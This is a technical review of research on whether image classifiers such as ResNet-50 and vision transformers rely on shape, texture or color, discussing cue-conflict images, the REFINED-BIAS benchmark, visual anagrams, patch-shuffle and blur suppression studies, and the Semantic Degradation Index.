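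Changing the appearance of the training images had a larger effect. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 as Hermann, Chen and Kornblith added changes one at a time.

| Training | Shape bias | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| + color distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
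| + Gaussian blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| + Gaussian noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| + distortions applied more often | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| + three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

The last two networks followed shape more often than texture without having seen a stylized image. They also classified about 30% of human-drawn sketches correctly, compared with 22% for the standard network. But their accuracy on ordinary photographs was several percentage points lower, which suggests that small crops and fine surface patterns help a network with the photographs it is normally tested on.

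Other changes had less effect. A network that used attention instead of convolution had a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for a matching CNN. SimCLR, which learns from unlabeled images by comparing distorted copies of them, had a shape bias of 37.0%. Ordinary training with labels and the same distortions gave 40.4%, so the distortions seem to have mattered more than the absence of labels.

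The researchers also applied the readout described earlier for AlexNet to a trained ResNet-50. A simple classifier using the activity in the network's last convolutional layer identified the shape of a cue-conflict image 66.2% of the time and the texture 80.9% of the time. The network's own answers matched the shape for only about 16% of the images. Much of the shape information was therefore still present near the end of the network but had little influence on the answer. The next step, which averages the activity over all positions in the image, removed some of it. In AlexNet, whose last layers don't do this averaging, shape became harder to read out over those layers while texture became easier.

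### Problems with the images

One of the main objections to the cue-conflict test is that style transfer changes the texture of the whole image, including the background. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, points out that this produces unnatural scenes and gives the network extra texture evidence. In an image of a cat with elephant skin, the elephant skin also covers the wall behind the cat, while the cat's outline occupies only a thin band of the image.

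In a control experiment in the original paper, Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white. People still preferred shape, and the networks preferred texture less strongly than they did with the style-transfer images. The background may therefore have contributed to the original result. However, the filled silhouettes also had sharper outlines and lacked inner contours such as eyes and wheels, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the background.

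The other objection is that many of the cues are hard to recognize. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. They named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. Their agreement with one another, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The relative visibility of shape and texture also varies from image to image. In one picture with the shape of a keyboard and the texture of an elephant, the keyboard is almost invisible.

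If people often can't tell what a texture is, their shape bias of 95.9% partly reflects the pictures and overstates how firmly they prefer shape. Poor recognition can't explain in the same way why networks chose the texture, since they evidently did recognize it. It does undermine any exact reading of the score. Nobody controlled how strong each cue was, so a shape bias of 22% doesn't mean that the network gives texture three or four times the weight of shape.

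The shape and texture cues also overlap. Kim and colleagues compared how well networks recognized each class in cue-conflict images, silhouettes and edge drawings. If style transfer kept the shape intact, recognition of the shape class should have correlated with recognition in both silhouettes and edge drawings. It correlated mainly with recognition in edge drawings, and recognition of the texture class was also related to the shape measures. The second result is unsurprising when a "bottle texture" consists of rows of whole bottles. A network that answers "bottle" could be responding to the outline of one of them, but its answer counts as texture.

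### Problems with the scoring

The original scoring considers only the 16 classes. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second for a picture with the shape of a cat, the scoring ignores "rabbit", which isn't among the 16, and counts the cat as recognized. Kim and colleagues found that a set of CNNs averaged 20% accuracy for shape and 30% for texture with the labels restricted this way, but 4% and 21% with all of ImageNet's classes allowed. In most cases, the networks' first answer among all the classes matched neither the shape nor the texture.

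Ordinary networks, however, favor texture with or without the restricted labels. When all classes are allowed, ResNet-50's shape bias falls from 22% to 19% and AlexNet's from 26% to 20%. The restriction does exaggerate how well networks recognize the images.

A more serious weakness is that the score is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often a network recognizes either cue. Shape bias can therefore rise because a network has become worse at recognizing texture, even if it is no better at recognizing shape. Kim and colleagues observed this in ResNets when they stored the networks' internal numbers at lower and lower precision, which damages everything the networks have learned. Shape bias on the cue-conflict images increased, while separate tests showed that the networks were getting worse at recognizing both shape and texture.

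### Testing shape and texture separately

To measure shape and texture recognition separately, Kim and colleagues built a benchmark called REFINED-BIAS. Each of its 6,000 images contains only one cue. Ten classes with distinctive shapes, such as clock and hourglass, appear as white contours on black. Ten other classes with distinctive surfaces, such as strawberry and cheetah, appear as rearranged patches cut from inside the object, which removes the outline. People named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures correctly, with kappas of 0.98 and 0.80. The task was easier than with cue-conflict images because each picture had only one thing to name. The networks also did much better, averaging 46% accuracy for shape and 63% for texture when all classes were allowed.

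The benchmark replaces accuracy with a measure based on ranks:

shape sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1/r_i

N is the number of shape images, and r_i is the position of the correct class in the network's full ranking for image i. If the correct class ranks first, second and hundredth in three images, shape sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.50. Accuracy would be 0.33, because second and hundredth place both count as errors. Texture sensitivity is calculated the same way on the texture images.

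The next table compares the two methods on five versions of ResNet-50, using figures from Kim and colleagues. Heavy augmentation here includes blending pairs of training images and pasting parts of one image into another. Adversarial training uses images with small changes designed to make the network fail.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias on cue-conflict images | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
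|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| The same, then fine-tuned on ImageNet | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Heavy augmentation | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Strong adversarial training | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The adversarially trained network had by far the highest shape bias but the lowest shape sensitivity. Heavy augmentation, by contrast, improved recognition of both cues but barely changed shape bias. The table also helps explain how the fine-tuned network beat the standard network on ImageNet without a higher shape bias. It had become better at recognizing shapes, although it still usually followed texture when the two cues disagreed.

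Measuring shape and texture sensitivity separately also helps with a dispute about how shape bias relates to accuracy. On cue-conflict images, shape bias tends to rise with ImageNet accuracy across different architectures, but to fall with it across different ways of training a ResNet-50. Kim and colleagues found that accuracy among the ResNet-50s rose with both shape sensitivity and texture sensitivity. If more accurate networks are more sensitive to both, a ratio of the two is a poor guide to a network's quality.

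REFINED-BIAS doesn't replace the conflict test, though, because none of its images contains a conflict. Kim and colleagues calculate a "shape preference" by dividing shape sensitivity by the sum of shape and texture sensitivity, which gives about 0.5 for the standard ResNet-50. The toy classifier that computes 3 × texture + 2 × shape would also score 0.5, because it recognizes either cue perfectly on its own, yet it follows texture in every conflict. ResNet-50's cue-conflict score of 0.22 and its shape preference of about 0.5 can both be right, since the first measures how often it follows shape in a conflict and the second compares how well it recognizes each cue on its own.

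The comparison also depends on how hard each set of ten classes is, because the shape images and texture images show different objects. When Kim and colleagues used less distinctive classes, their benchmark no longer showed any reliable effect of training methods meant to promote shape. They had also judged the benchmark partly by whether it showed such effects, which assumes that the methods work as intended. White contours on black are also as unlike photographs as the line drawings that Geirhos and colleagues had set aside. An average accuracy of 46% shows that networks can often classify these images, but the unfamiliar format may still lower accuracy.

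### The same pieces in two arrangements

A contour drawing contains both global and local shape, so a network might recognize a clock from its hands alone. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which only the arrangement of parts identifies the object. An image generator makes 16 square pieces that form one object, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different object, such as an elephant, in another. A network gets credit only if it names both objects. With nine possible categories, guessing would succeed about 1.2% of the time.

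BagNets, which can't compare distant parts of an image, scored between 1.4% and 5.5%. Their low scores also show that new patterns along the seams between pieces don't reveal the answer. A standard ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. The best of the 86 networks came close to human performance.

Doshi and colleagues then compared this score with shape bias and found a correlation of 0.64 across the networks, so one accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Training on stylized images and adversarial training both raised shape bias a good deal but left the anagram score almost unchanged. Kim and colleagues had found that training with stylized images improves the recognition of contour drawings. Together, the results suggest that such training helps networks use local contours more than it helps them use the overall arrangement.

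The anagram score also predicted other behavior better than shape bias did. Its correlation with robustness to noise was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for shape bias. For a measure of how much a network uses the foreground object rather than the background, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.32.

Some of the highest scores came from vision-language encoders, networks that learn by matching images with their captions. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 23.6% on the anagrams. SigLIP, a vision-language encoder with the same type of architecture and almost the same ImageNet accuracy, scored 77.8%. Captions aren't necessary for a high score, since a DINOv2 transformer trained on images alone reached 61.1%. That network's score depended on its middle layers combining information from distant parts of the image. When Doshi and colleagues let each patch use only its close neighbors in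 those layers, the score collapsed, but blocking the close neighbors barely lowered it.

Part of the gap between SigLIP and the ImageNet-trained transformer may come from familiarity with paintings rather than sensitivity to shape. The anagrams look like paintings, and SigLIP, which was trained on captioned images from the web, has probably seen many more paintings than a network trained on ImageNet photographs.

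Results on the cue-conflict images are less definite for vision-language encoders. Kim and colleagues added a simple classifier to each of three versions of OpenCLIP. Only one version had a statistically significant shape preference on the cue-conflict images, while all three did on REFINED-BIAS. Both groups tested image encoders used as classifiers. A complete system that answers questions in words might behave differently, because the wording of the question could also affect whether it reports the shape or the texture.

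### Is texture bias built into CNNs?

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith had traced the preference for texture mainly to training data. In a position paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Kayyam argued instead that it comes from convolution itself. Small filters respond to local patterns, and pooling, which merges responses from nearby positions, discards the exact spatial relations that make up a global shape. On this view, more data or better augmentation can change a network's answers but not its underlying tendency. In the abstract of the paper, *Position*, Kayyam adds that researchers reporting a shape bias have often mistaken sensitivity to local contours for an understanding of global shape. The anagram results give that claim some support.

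Kayyam's own experiment uses pictures of only 28 × 28 pixels. Every square in the training set is filled with a grating and every circle with dots, so either shape or texture is enough to solve the task. The objects vary in size and position, and the background is neutral. Kayyam trained small networks from scratch on 5,000 of these pictures, without augmentation, and averaged the results over ten runs. There were four test conditions:

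| Test condition | What the picture contains |
|---|---|
| Shape and texture | The same pairings as in training |
| Cue conflict | Squares with dots, circles with gratings |
| Texture only | A grating or dots across the whole picture |
| Shape only | A square or circle without its texture |

All the networks were almost perfect when the cues agreed, but they followed the texture when the cues conflicted. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. A CNN modified so that only a few of its units are active at once made more use of shape, but not in versions of the test with handwritten digits and clothing.

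The experiment shows that a preference for texture can arise without ImageNet, small random crops or textured backgrounds, and that networks don't automatically learn to use every cue that predicts the label. These findings are easy to check because the pictures are small and the experimenter controls everything in them.

These results are much weaker evidence about the cause. Kayyam also tested a multilayer perceptron, an older type of network without local filters, and it too did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so convolution can't be the whole explanation. The stimuli themselves may favor texture. A square 12 pixels wide covers 144 pixels and a circle of the same width covers about 113, so the shapes differ by only about 31 pixels, all at the corners. The gratings and dots differ across the entire interior. In the texture-only condition, the pattern fills the whole picture,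 which gives the network more texture than it had in training, while the shape-only condition uses a kind of object absent from its training images.

The pictures also don't test global shape very well, because one corner is enough to distinguish a square from a circle. And they don't show how much a large network relies on texture in real photographs, where textures vary within a class and objects have many recognizable parts. The results from Stylized-ImageNet are more informative about that. Of the conflicting images that a full-sized CNN classified by either shape or texture, it classified 78% by texture. When only the training images were changed, it classified 81% by shape. Convolution may make texture easier to learn, but it doesn't determine which cue a trained network will follow.

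## Removing shape or texture from ordinary images

Cue-conflict images test which cue a network prefers when shape and texture disagree, but in an ordinary photograph of a cat, both indicate a cat. Burgert and colleagues therefore measured how much networks rely on each property by weakening one at a time in ordinary photographs and recording how much accuracy people and networks lost. They concluded that ImageNet-trained CNNs depend mainly on local shape. In July 2026, Jiang and colleagues made a similar comparison with different transformations and found that CNNs depend more on texture than on shape.

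### Why measure reliance?

Burgert and colleagues argue that when an image's shape and texture conflict, a network may follow the texture because it is more conspicuous, not because the network needs it. In such images the texture covers even the background, and the same network might classify ordinary photographs well with much less texture.

They also question the human part of the original experiment. Participants answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have nudged them toward shape when they were unsure.

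Cue-conflict images also need classes with both a recognizable outline and a recognizable surface, which rules out most medical and satellite images. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where three of the four researchers work, says in its announcement *New Study Challenges Long-Held Assumption About How AI “Sees” Images* that the project grew out of an attempt to compare models trained on everyday photographs with models trained on satellite images. A suppression test needs only labeled images and a transformation, so researchers can run it on either kind of image.

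### Testing people and networks

The main experiment used 800 photographs, 50 for each of 16 everyday categories. Burgert and colleagues took them from ImageNet's validation set, which is kept apart from the training images, and chose the ones a ResNet-50 classified most confidently. There were too few images of airplanes, knives and ovens, so they added more by hand.

Each photograph had five versions: the original, a 3 × 3 patch shuffle to suppress global shape, a 6 × 6 patch shuffle to suppress local shape, a smoothed version to suppress texture, and a grayscale version. The smoothing used the bilateral filter described earlier, with a neighborhood of 12 pixels instead of 11.

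Each of the twenty participants saw only one version of any photograph, so nobody could recognize a shuffled image from having seen the original. As in the cue-conflict experiment, each picture appeared only briefly and was followed by visual noise. Participants then clicked on one of 16 category names or on "not clear". The earlier experiment had used silhouettes instead of category names.

To score the networks, the researchers added up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes in each category. They counted an answer as correct only if the right category's total was more than 0.5. The table gives accuracy on the original photographs and relative accuracy on the transformed ones.

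| | Original accuracy | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-50, older training | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| ViT | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| CLIP-ViT | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

ConvNeXtV2 is a recent CNN, and CLIP-ViT is a vision transformer trained to match images with captions. ResNet-50's older training varied the images only by random cropping and mirroring. Its newer training lasted longer and changed the images in many more ways.

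The older ResNet-50 lost about as much accuracy from the 3 × 3 shuffle as from smoothing, so the evidence that it relies on local shape comes from the 6 × 6 shuffle, which left it with 28% of its accuracy. People also lost the most under that shuffle, but they kept 76%. Newer training raised ResNet-50's figure to 62% without changing the architecture, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that dependence on local shape isn't built into CNNs. Architecture or size may still matter. Despite modern training, EfficientNet, which is slightly larger than ResNet-50, kept only 24%, and the much smaller MobileNetV3 kept only 22%.

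Part of the gap between people and networks comes from the 0.5 threshold, since a person can click "cat" without being more than 50% sure. When the researchers accepted the highest-scoring category instead, ConvNeXtV2's figure for the 6 × 6 shuffle rose from 0.65 to 0.75, almost the same as people's. Each network's largest drop still came under the 6 × 6 shuffle.

The paper's title says that ImageNet-trained CNNs "are not biased towards texture", but in the cue-conflict literature "bias" means preference, which this experiment doesn't test.

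### Easy photographs, grid lines and training recipes

Choosing photographs that a ResNet-50 classified with confidence probably made the test easier. A network is likely to be most confident when several cues agree strongly, and in such a photograph it can lose one cue and still answer correctly. The choice may therefore understate how much networks rely on each property. It also favors ResNet-50 over other networks on the unaltered photographs.

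Results for all 1,000 ImageNet classes support this suspicion. Burgert and colleagues computed a ResNet-50's relative accuracy for each class, which averaged 0.62 after smoothing and 0.24 after the 6 × 6 shuffle. Smoothing reduced accuracy by an average of 38%, about twice the reduction for the older ResNet-50 in the main experiment. These photographs were not selected for confidence, and the task was harder, since telling two breeds of dog apart takes more detail than telling a dog from a car.

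Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes. The exceptions are mostly unsurprising. Corn, zebras, spider's webs and stone walls were among the classes that lost unusually little from shuffling. Bath towels, alligators and Chesapeake Bay retrievers lost unusually much from smoothing.

Patch shuffle also draws a grid of straight edges across the picture. To measure the effect of those edges, the researchers copied strips two pixels wide from the borders of a shuffled image and laid them over the original, leaving everything else in place. With an 8 × 8 grid, the results were:

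| | Grid lines only | Full shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older training | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.91 | 0.35 |

Burgert and colleagues correctly conclude that grid lines alone don't explain the loss under shuffling. But the lines alone remove 46% of the older ResNet-50's accuracy, about half of the total loss of 93%. For the newer ResNet-50, they account for about two thirds of the total loss. The lines interrupt some contours, so part of this loss may come from damage to shape. Even so, much of the apparent reliance on local shape could be a reaction to the artificial lines.

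The newer networks may also have done better because their training resembled the tests. Many of them trained with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and so produces cut borders and isolated fragments of objects. The researchers acknowledge that such augmentations resemble their tests, and their figures suggest that this matters. They compiled the networks' training settings from papers and published code. Excluding CLIP, the seven networks trained with CutMix kept between 44% and 73% of their accuracy under the 6 × 6 shuffle, while the four trained without it kept between 22% and 42%. CutMix usually came with other improvements, so this pattern doesn't prove that it was the cause. If it did help, it may have taught networks to recognize an object from a fragment, which would be a real change in what information they can use. It doesn't seem to have made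 the grid lines harmless, because the lines alone reduced the newer ResNet-50's accuracy as much as the older one's.

### Natural, medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues then ran the test on five datasets from each of three fields, always with a ResNet-50 and simple augmentation. The natural image datasets included pets, flowers and ImageNet. The medical ones included tissue slides, blood cells, skin lesions, retinas and chest X-rays. The satellite and aerial images showed land uses such as farmland and beaches. They increased the strength of each transformation step by step. Because the number of classes varied, they measured chance-corrected relative accuracy.

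| Images | Shape suppression | Texture suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Largest losses, growing as the patches get smaller | Small losses in networks first trained on ImageNet |
| Medical | Smaller losses than for natural images | Moderate losses for tissue and blood cells, little for retinas and skin lesions |
| Satellite and aerial | Smaller losses than for natural images | Substantial losses on all five datasets |

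The result for satellite images makes sense because a field of crops looks much the same after its pieces are shuffled. Shuffling therefore keeps most of the useful information, whereas smoothing removes the furrows. The result depends on the images as much as on the networks, since a different network would lose the same information.

Satellite classifiers pretrained on ImageNet lost up to 20% less than those trained from scratch when texture or color was suppressed, but up to 7% more when shape was suppressed. On natural images, pretrained networks were also less sensitive to smoothing.

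Some of the medical results are hard to interpret because the networks weren't very accurate even on the original images. The retina network labeled only 57.5% of them correctly. A network that has learned little about the retina can't lose much accuracy, whichever property the researchers suppress.

The researchers also suppressed two properties at once in the natural images, to check whether networks cope with losing one cue by using another. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower when only texture remained, and close to chance when only color remained. This order agrees with the single-property tests. But the researchers used the same shuffle and filter, so the result doesn't answer the objection that one of them does more damage than the other.

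### The Semantic Degradation Index

Jiang and colleagues start from that objection. If the shuffle destroys more class information than the filter does, even a network that relies equally on shape and texture will lose more accuracy under the shuffle. The metrics for checking the operators can't correct for this, because they don't measure class information.

To measure the damage from each transformation on a common scale, Jiang and colleagues propose the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI). It estimates, without using the networks under test, how much harder a transformation makes it to tell the categories apart. They rebuilt the set of 16 categories with 50 images each and computed the index as follows.

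They first describe each image with wavelets, wave patterns that each cover a small area. A wavelet coefficient measures how strongly a pattern of a given size and direction appears at a given place. They shrink the image to 128 × 128 pixels and analyze it whole, in quarters and in sixteenths, for a total of 21 regions. In every region and color channel, they record the sizes of the coefficients on a logarithmic scale.

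This gives a very long list of numbers for each image. Principal component analysis shortens the list to at most 512 numbers by keeping the directions in which images vary most. Linear discriminant analysis then finds combinations of these numbers that bring images of the same category close together and separate different categories. With 16 categories there are at most 15 such combinations, so each image becomes a point in a space of up to 15 dimensions. The researchers fit all these steps on the untransformed images, then apply them unchanged to the blurred or distorted ones.

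In that space they measure two kinds of spread. Let z_i be the point for image i, μ_k the average of the n_k images in category k, and μ the average of all images. Then

S_B = Σ_k n_k ‖μ_k − μ‖²

S_W = Σ_k Σ_(i in k) ‖z_i − μ_k‖²

S_B is large when the categories lie far apart, and S_W is large when the images within a category are scattered. Their ratio measures how separable the categories are:

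J = S_B / (S_W + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The index compares this ratio before and after the transformation:

SDI = 1 − J_condition / J_clean

An SDI of 0 means that the categories are as separable as before, and an SDI of 1 means that their averages coincide.

In a one-dimensional example, two cats lie at 2 and 4, and two dogs at −2 and −4. The category averages are 3 and −3 and the overall average is 0, so S_B = 4 × 3² = 36. Every animal is 1 away from its category's average, so S_W = 4 and J = 9. After blurring, the cats lie at 1 and 3 and the dogs at −1 and −3, so S_B = 4 × 2² = 16, S_W is still 4, and J = 4. The SDI is 1 − 4/9, or about 0.56. A classifier with its threshold at zero would still make no mistakes, because every cat is above zero and every dog below it. The SDI measures the margin between categories rather than the number of errors.

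Each setting of a transformation yields one SDI and one relative accuracy per network. Jiang and colleagues used many settings of Gaussian blur to suppress texture and of grid distortion to suppress shape. Over the range of SDI values that both transformations covered, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy under blur than under grid distortion at similar SDI values. The researchers take this as evidence that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, at least under these two transformations.

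### Does equal SDI mean equal damage?

The reply adds the index and also replaces the bilateral filter and the patch shuffle, the two main transformations on which Burgert and colleagues had based their ranking. Jiang and colleagues also report results at one fixed setting per transformation, without matching the SDI, and these help to separate the effects of the two changes.

| CNN | Relative accuracy, Gaussian blur | Relative accuracy, grid distortion |
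|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| EfficientNet | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

Four of the five CNNs lose more under blur here even before matching. Matching by SDI changes the order only for EfficientNet, so most of the reversal seems to come from the new transformations rather than the index. Isolating the effect of the index would require placing the original filter and shuffle on the SDI scale.

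The new transformations also favor the new conclusion. Gaussian blur softens contours along with texture, so some of the drop in accuracy under blur may come from losing local shape. Grid distortion bends the picture without cutting it, so a cat's ear may be stretched but is still a pointed ear attached to a head. If CNNs depend on local shape, as Burgert and colleagues believe, they should cope better with a smooth distortion than with 36 scattered pieces.

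The scale also has problems, because the researchers fit the 15 combinations on the same 800 images they use to compute J_clean. With up to 512 numbers per image and only 800 images, discriminant analysis can find combinations that separate the categories partly by chance. This chance separation makes J_clean too high, and it tends to vanish when the images change in almost any way, even if every object stays recognizable. A harmless transformation therefore gets an SDI above zero. Fitting the combinations on one set of photographs and measuring separability on another would avoid this.

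The wavelet description also depends on position, because each coefficient belongs to a particular place in the image. Jiang and colleagues had criticized older shape metrics for falling sharply after a five-pixel shift, and their own index may share that weakness to some degree. Grid distortion moves nearly everything, so its SDI may overstate the damage, which would make CNNs look more tolerant of shape suppression than they are. The SDI for blur could have a similar error. The researchers rescale every wavelet coefficient to the same average variation, so faint, fine patterns count as much as strong, coarse ones, and blur removes the faint ones first. It's hard to say which error is larger.

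The researchers report broadly similar trends with three other measures of separability, so the result is less likely to depend on the exact formula for J. But changing the formula doesn't correct a fault in the underlying features. The researchers limit their conclusion to the operators, models, images and features they used.

### Shuffled patches and vision transformers

Vision transformers already cut an image into patches, and they add a position code to each one because attention takes no account of where a patch lies. If an experimenter shuffles exactly these patches, each one keeps its content and only its position code is wrong.

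Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, cut images into grids and shuffled the pieces. DeiT, a family of transformers trained on ImageNet, kept more accuracy than CNNs. Among the finer grids, accuracy was highest when the pieces matched the network's own 14 × 14 patches. A DeiT trained without position codes still classified ordinary images reasonably well and lost even less accuracy when the pieces were shuffled. These networks can apparently classify many images without information about where the patches belong.

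*Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports results for a larger transformer that reads 384 × 384 pixel images in 16 × 16 patches. The model classified 84.1% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, and 57.8% after the researchers cut the images into 144 squares of 32 × 32 pixels and shuffled them. Each of those squares holds four complete patches. With squares of 24 × 24 pixels, whose borders run through the patches, accuracy fell to 32.9%, compared with 9.2% for a similar CNN. The smaller squares also contain less of the object, so misalignment explains only part of the drop from 57.8%.

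The researchers describe the shuffled images as unrecognizable to people, but they didn't test anyone. They infer that the transformer relies heavily on features that don't indicate the class to people. They then trained the same architecture only on shuffled images. It reached 79.1% on ordinary photographs, five percentage points below the standard network. On ImageNet-R, a collection of cartoons, paintings and other renditions of ImageNet classes, it scored 17 points below the standard network, a drop of nearly half. Transformers trained on shuffled, rotated or otherwise rearranged patches also chose texture 5 to 31 points more often in cue-conflict images. The information inside small patches is therefore nearly sufficient for classifying photographs, but it transfers poorly to drawings.

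Qin et al. treat high accuracy on shuffled images as a warning that the network uses local features of doubtful value, while Burgert et al. see such accuracy as a sign of a balanced, more human profile, since people also do well on the 6 × 6 shuffle. High accuracy shows only that the pieces contain enough information for a correct answer. It doesn't show whether the network used their texture or their local shape, or whether it also uses the arrangement when the image is intact. In the anagram tests, some of the networks most sensitive to arrangement were vision-language encoders, and CLIP, which is also a vision-language encoder, was among the networks most tolerant of shuffling.

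Qin and colleagues tried to train this tolerance away. For each training image, they added a copy with shuffled, rotated or replaced patches and taught the transformer to spread its probability evenly over all classes for the copy. Accuracy on such images fell almost to the level of guessing. The network may have learned mainly to detect the cuts and spread its probability evenly in response, while classifying intact photographs much as before. In one version trained with rotated patches, the share of texture answers on cue-conflict images fell only from 71.7% to 66.5%, and accuracy on ImageNet-R rose only from 20.3% to 21.4%. A suppression test would nevertheless suggest that the network relies completely on the arrangement of the patches.

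Training on stylized images has given mixed results. When Naseer and colleagues trained DeiT on Stylized-ImageNet, it lost its advantage over a CNN trained on the same images, and both lost accuracy at a similar rate under shuffling. The transformer may have come to depend on global shape, but the change could equally have come from switching off the heavy augmentation that DeiT normally trains with. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports that a model trained on Stylized-ImageNet lost accuracy at about the same rate as the ordinary baseline under both patch shuffle and patch rotation. As in the anagram tests, a higher shape bias didn't make the model depend more on the overall arrangement.

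It is also unclear how much of the transformers' tolerance comes from their architecture. In the experiment by Burgert and colleagues, the ViT kept 64% of its accuracy under the 6 × 6 shuffle, and the ResNet-50 with newer training kept 62%. The pieces were about 37 pixels wide, so they didn't line up with the ViT's patches. Two other transformers, DeiT and Swin, kept 73% and 71%. Jiang and colleagues found that their five transformers kept more accuracy than their five CNNs at most levels of blur, but under grid distortion they did so mainly when the distortion was severe.

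The second group also used brain recordings from eight people who had looked at thousands of photographs. They fitted a linear formula that uses a network's internal activity to predict the brain's response to a photograph, then fed the network a blurred or distorted version. The predictions worsened less for transformers than for CNNs. Since the formula was always predicting the response to the original photograph, this shows that the transformers' internal activity changed less in the respects that matter for the prediction, but not which property of the photograph they rely on.

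### What both suppression studies support

The two studies reach opposite conclusions but agree on a good deal. A ResNet-50 keeps most of its accuracy when an experimenter smooths an image's texture, rearranges nine large pieces of it or bends the whole picture. At these strengths, neither intact texture nor an intact overall arrangement is necessary to classify most photographs of everyday categories.

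The largest drop in performance in either study's main comparison came from cutting the image into 36 pieces, which breaks up parts such as ears and wheels. Gaussian blur lowered the performance of most of the CNNs more than grid distortion did, and it weakens both the edges of those parts and the surface detail between them. Both results are consistent with a network that depends on detail within small regions, but they don't establish whether that detail is texture or local shape, because neither transformation damages one without damaging the other.

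The studies therefore don't support a general ranking of shape and texture. Shape appears to matter more when the tests use a bilateral filter and a fine shuffle, but texture appears to matter more when they use Gaussian blur and a smooth distortion. Comparing networks under the same transformation is more reliable, since every network receives the same damaged images. In these comparisons, both studies found that most transformers lose less performance than older CNNs, and Burgert and colleagues showed that better training closes much of the gap.

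## Removing color

Burgert and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues disagree about shape and texture, but their results on color are similar. Converting photographs to grayscale reduced accuracy less than shuffling, distorting or smoothing them did in 21 of the 22 networks they tested. Yet other networks lost most of their accuracy on gray photographs of birds and flowers. Results also depend on how the experimenter changes the colors. A network may need colors to be present or to be correct, or it may fail only because the change turned the whole picture dark blue.

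### What each color change tests

Grayscale conversion tests whether a network relies on hue and saturation. Channel shuffling and large hue rotations keep the picture colorful but make the colors wrong, so they test whether the network relies on the correct colors. Removing a channel also darkens the picture and gives it a strong color cast, so it tests tolerance of those changes as well as dependence on the channel. Mild color jitter tests tolerance of small color changes, such as the differences between two cameras.

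A classifier can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose half the photographs in a dataset show a cat on a yellow blanket, the other half show a dog on a blue one, and a classifier has learned to use only the blanket's color. It adds the blanket's red and green values, subtracts the blue value, and labels the photograph "cat" if the result is above 165.

| Change | Cat's blanket (R, G, B) | Score | Dog's blanket (R, G, B) | Score | Accuracy |
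|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 230, 200, 60 | 370 | 50, 80, 170 | −40 | 100% |
| Saturation cut to 80% | 223, 199, 87 | 335 | 56, 80, 152 | −16 | 100% |
| Grayscale | 193, 193, 193 | 193 | 81, 81, 81 | 81 | 100% |
| Red channel removed | 0, 200, 60 | 140 | 0, 80, 170 | −90 | 50% |
| Channels reordered to G, B, R | 200, 60, 230 | 30 | 80, 170, 50 | 200 | 0% |
| Hue rotated by 180° | 60, 90, 230 | −80 | 170, 140, 50 | 260 | 0% |

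This classifier uses only the blanket's color, yet it gets every gray picture right because the blankets still differ in luminance. The yellow one turns light gray and the blue one dark gray. An experimenter who tried only grayscale would measure a relative accuracy of 1 and conclude that the classifier doesn't rely on color. Reordering the channels or rotating the hue reveals that it does. Giving all the gray pictures the same brightness also reveals this, because with both blankets at 137 the classifier would call every animal a dog.

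Grayscale conversion also preserves legitimate brightness cues. A network that distinguishes polar bears from brown bears by how light their fur is will pass the test, although most people would say it uses the bears' color.

### Everyday photographs in grayscale

People hardly need color to recognize everyday categories. In the experiment by Burgert and colleagues, their relative accuracy on gray photographs was 0.999, compared with 0.98 for CLIP-ViT, 0.95 for the ResNet-50 with newer training and 0.92 for the one with older training. The small MobileNetV3 scored lowest, at 0.86.

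Jiang and colleagues found that five CNNs kept an average of 91.5% of their accuracy on grayscale images and five vision transformers kept 96.1%. The two groups overlapped, since the CNN MobileNetV4 kept 95.4% and a transformer trained on ImageNet kept 90.3%. ResNet-50 kept 87.6%, about five points less than the older ResNet-50 in the other study. That difference is about as large as the gap between the group averages, so small differences between networks from separate studies are weak evidence that one relies more on color.

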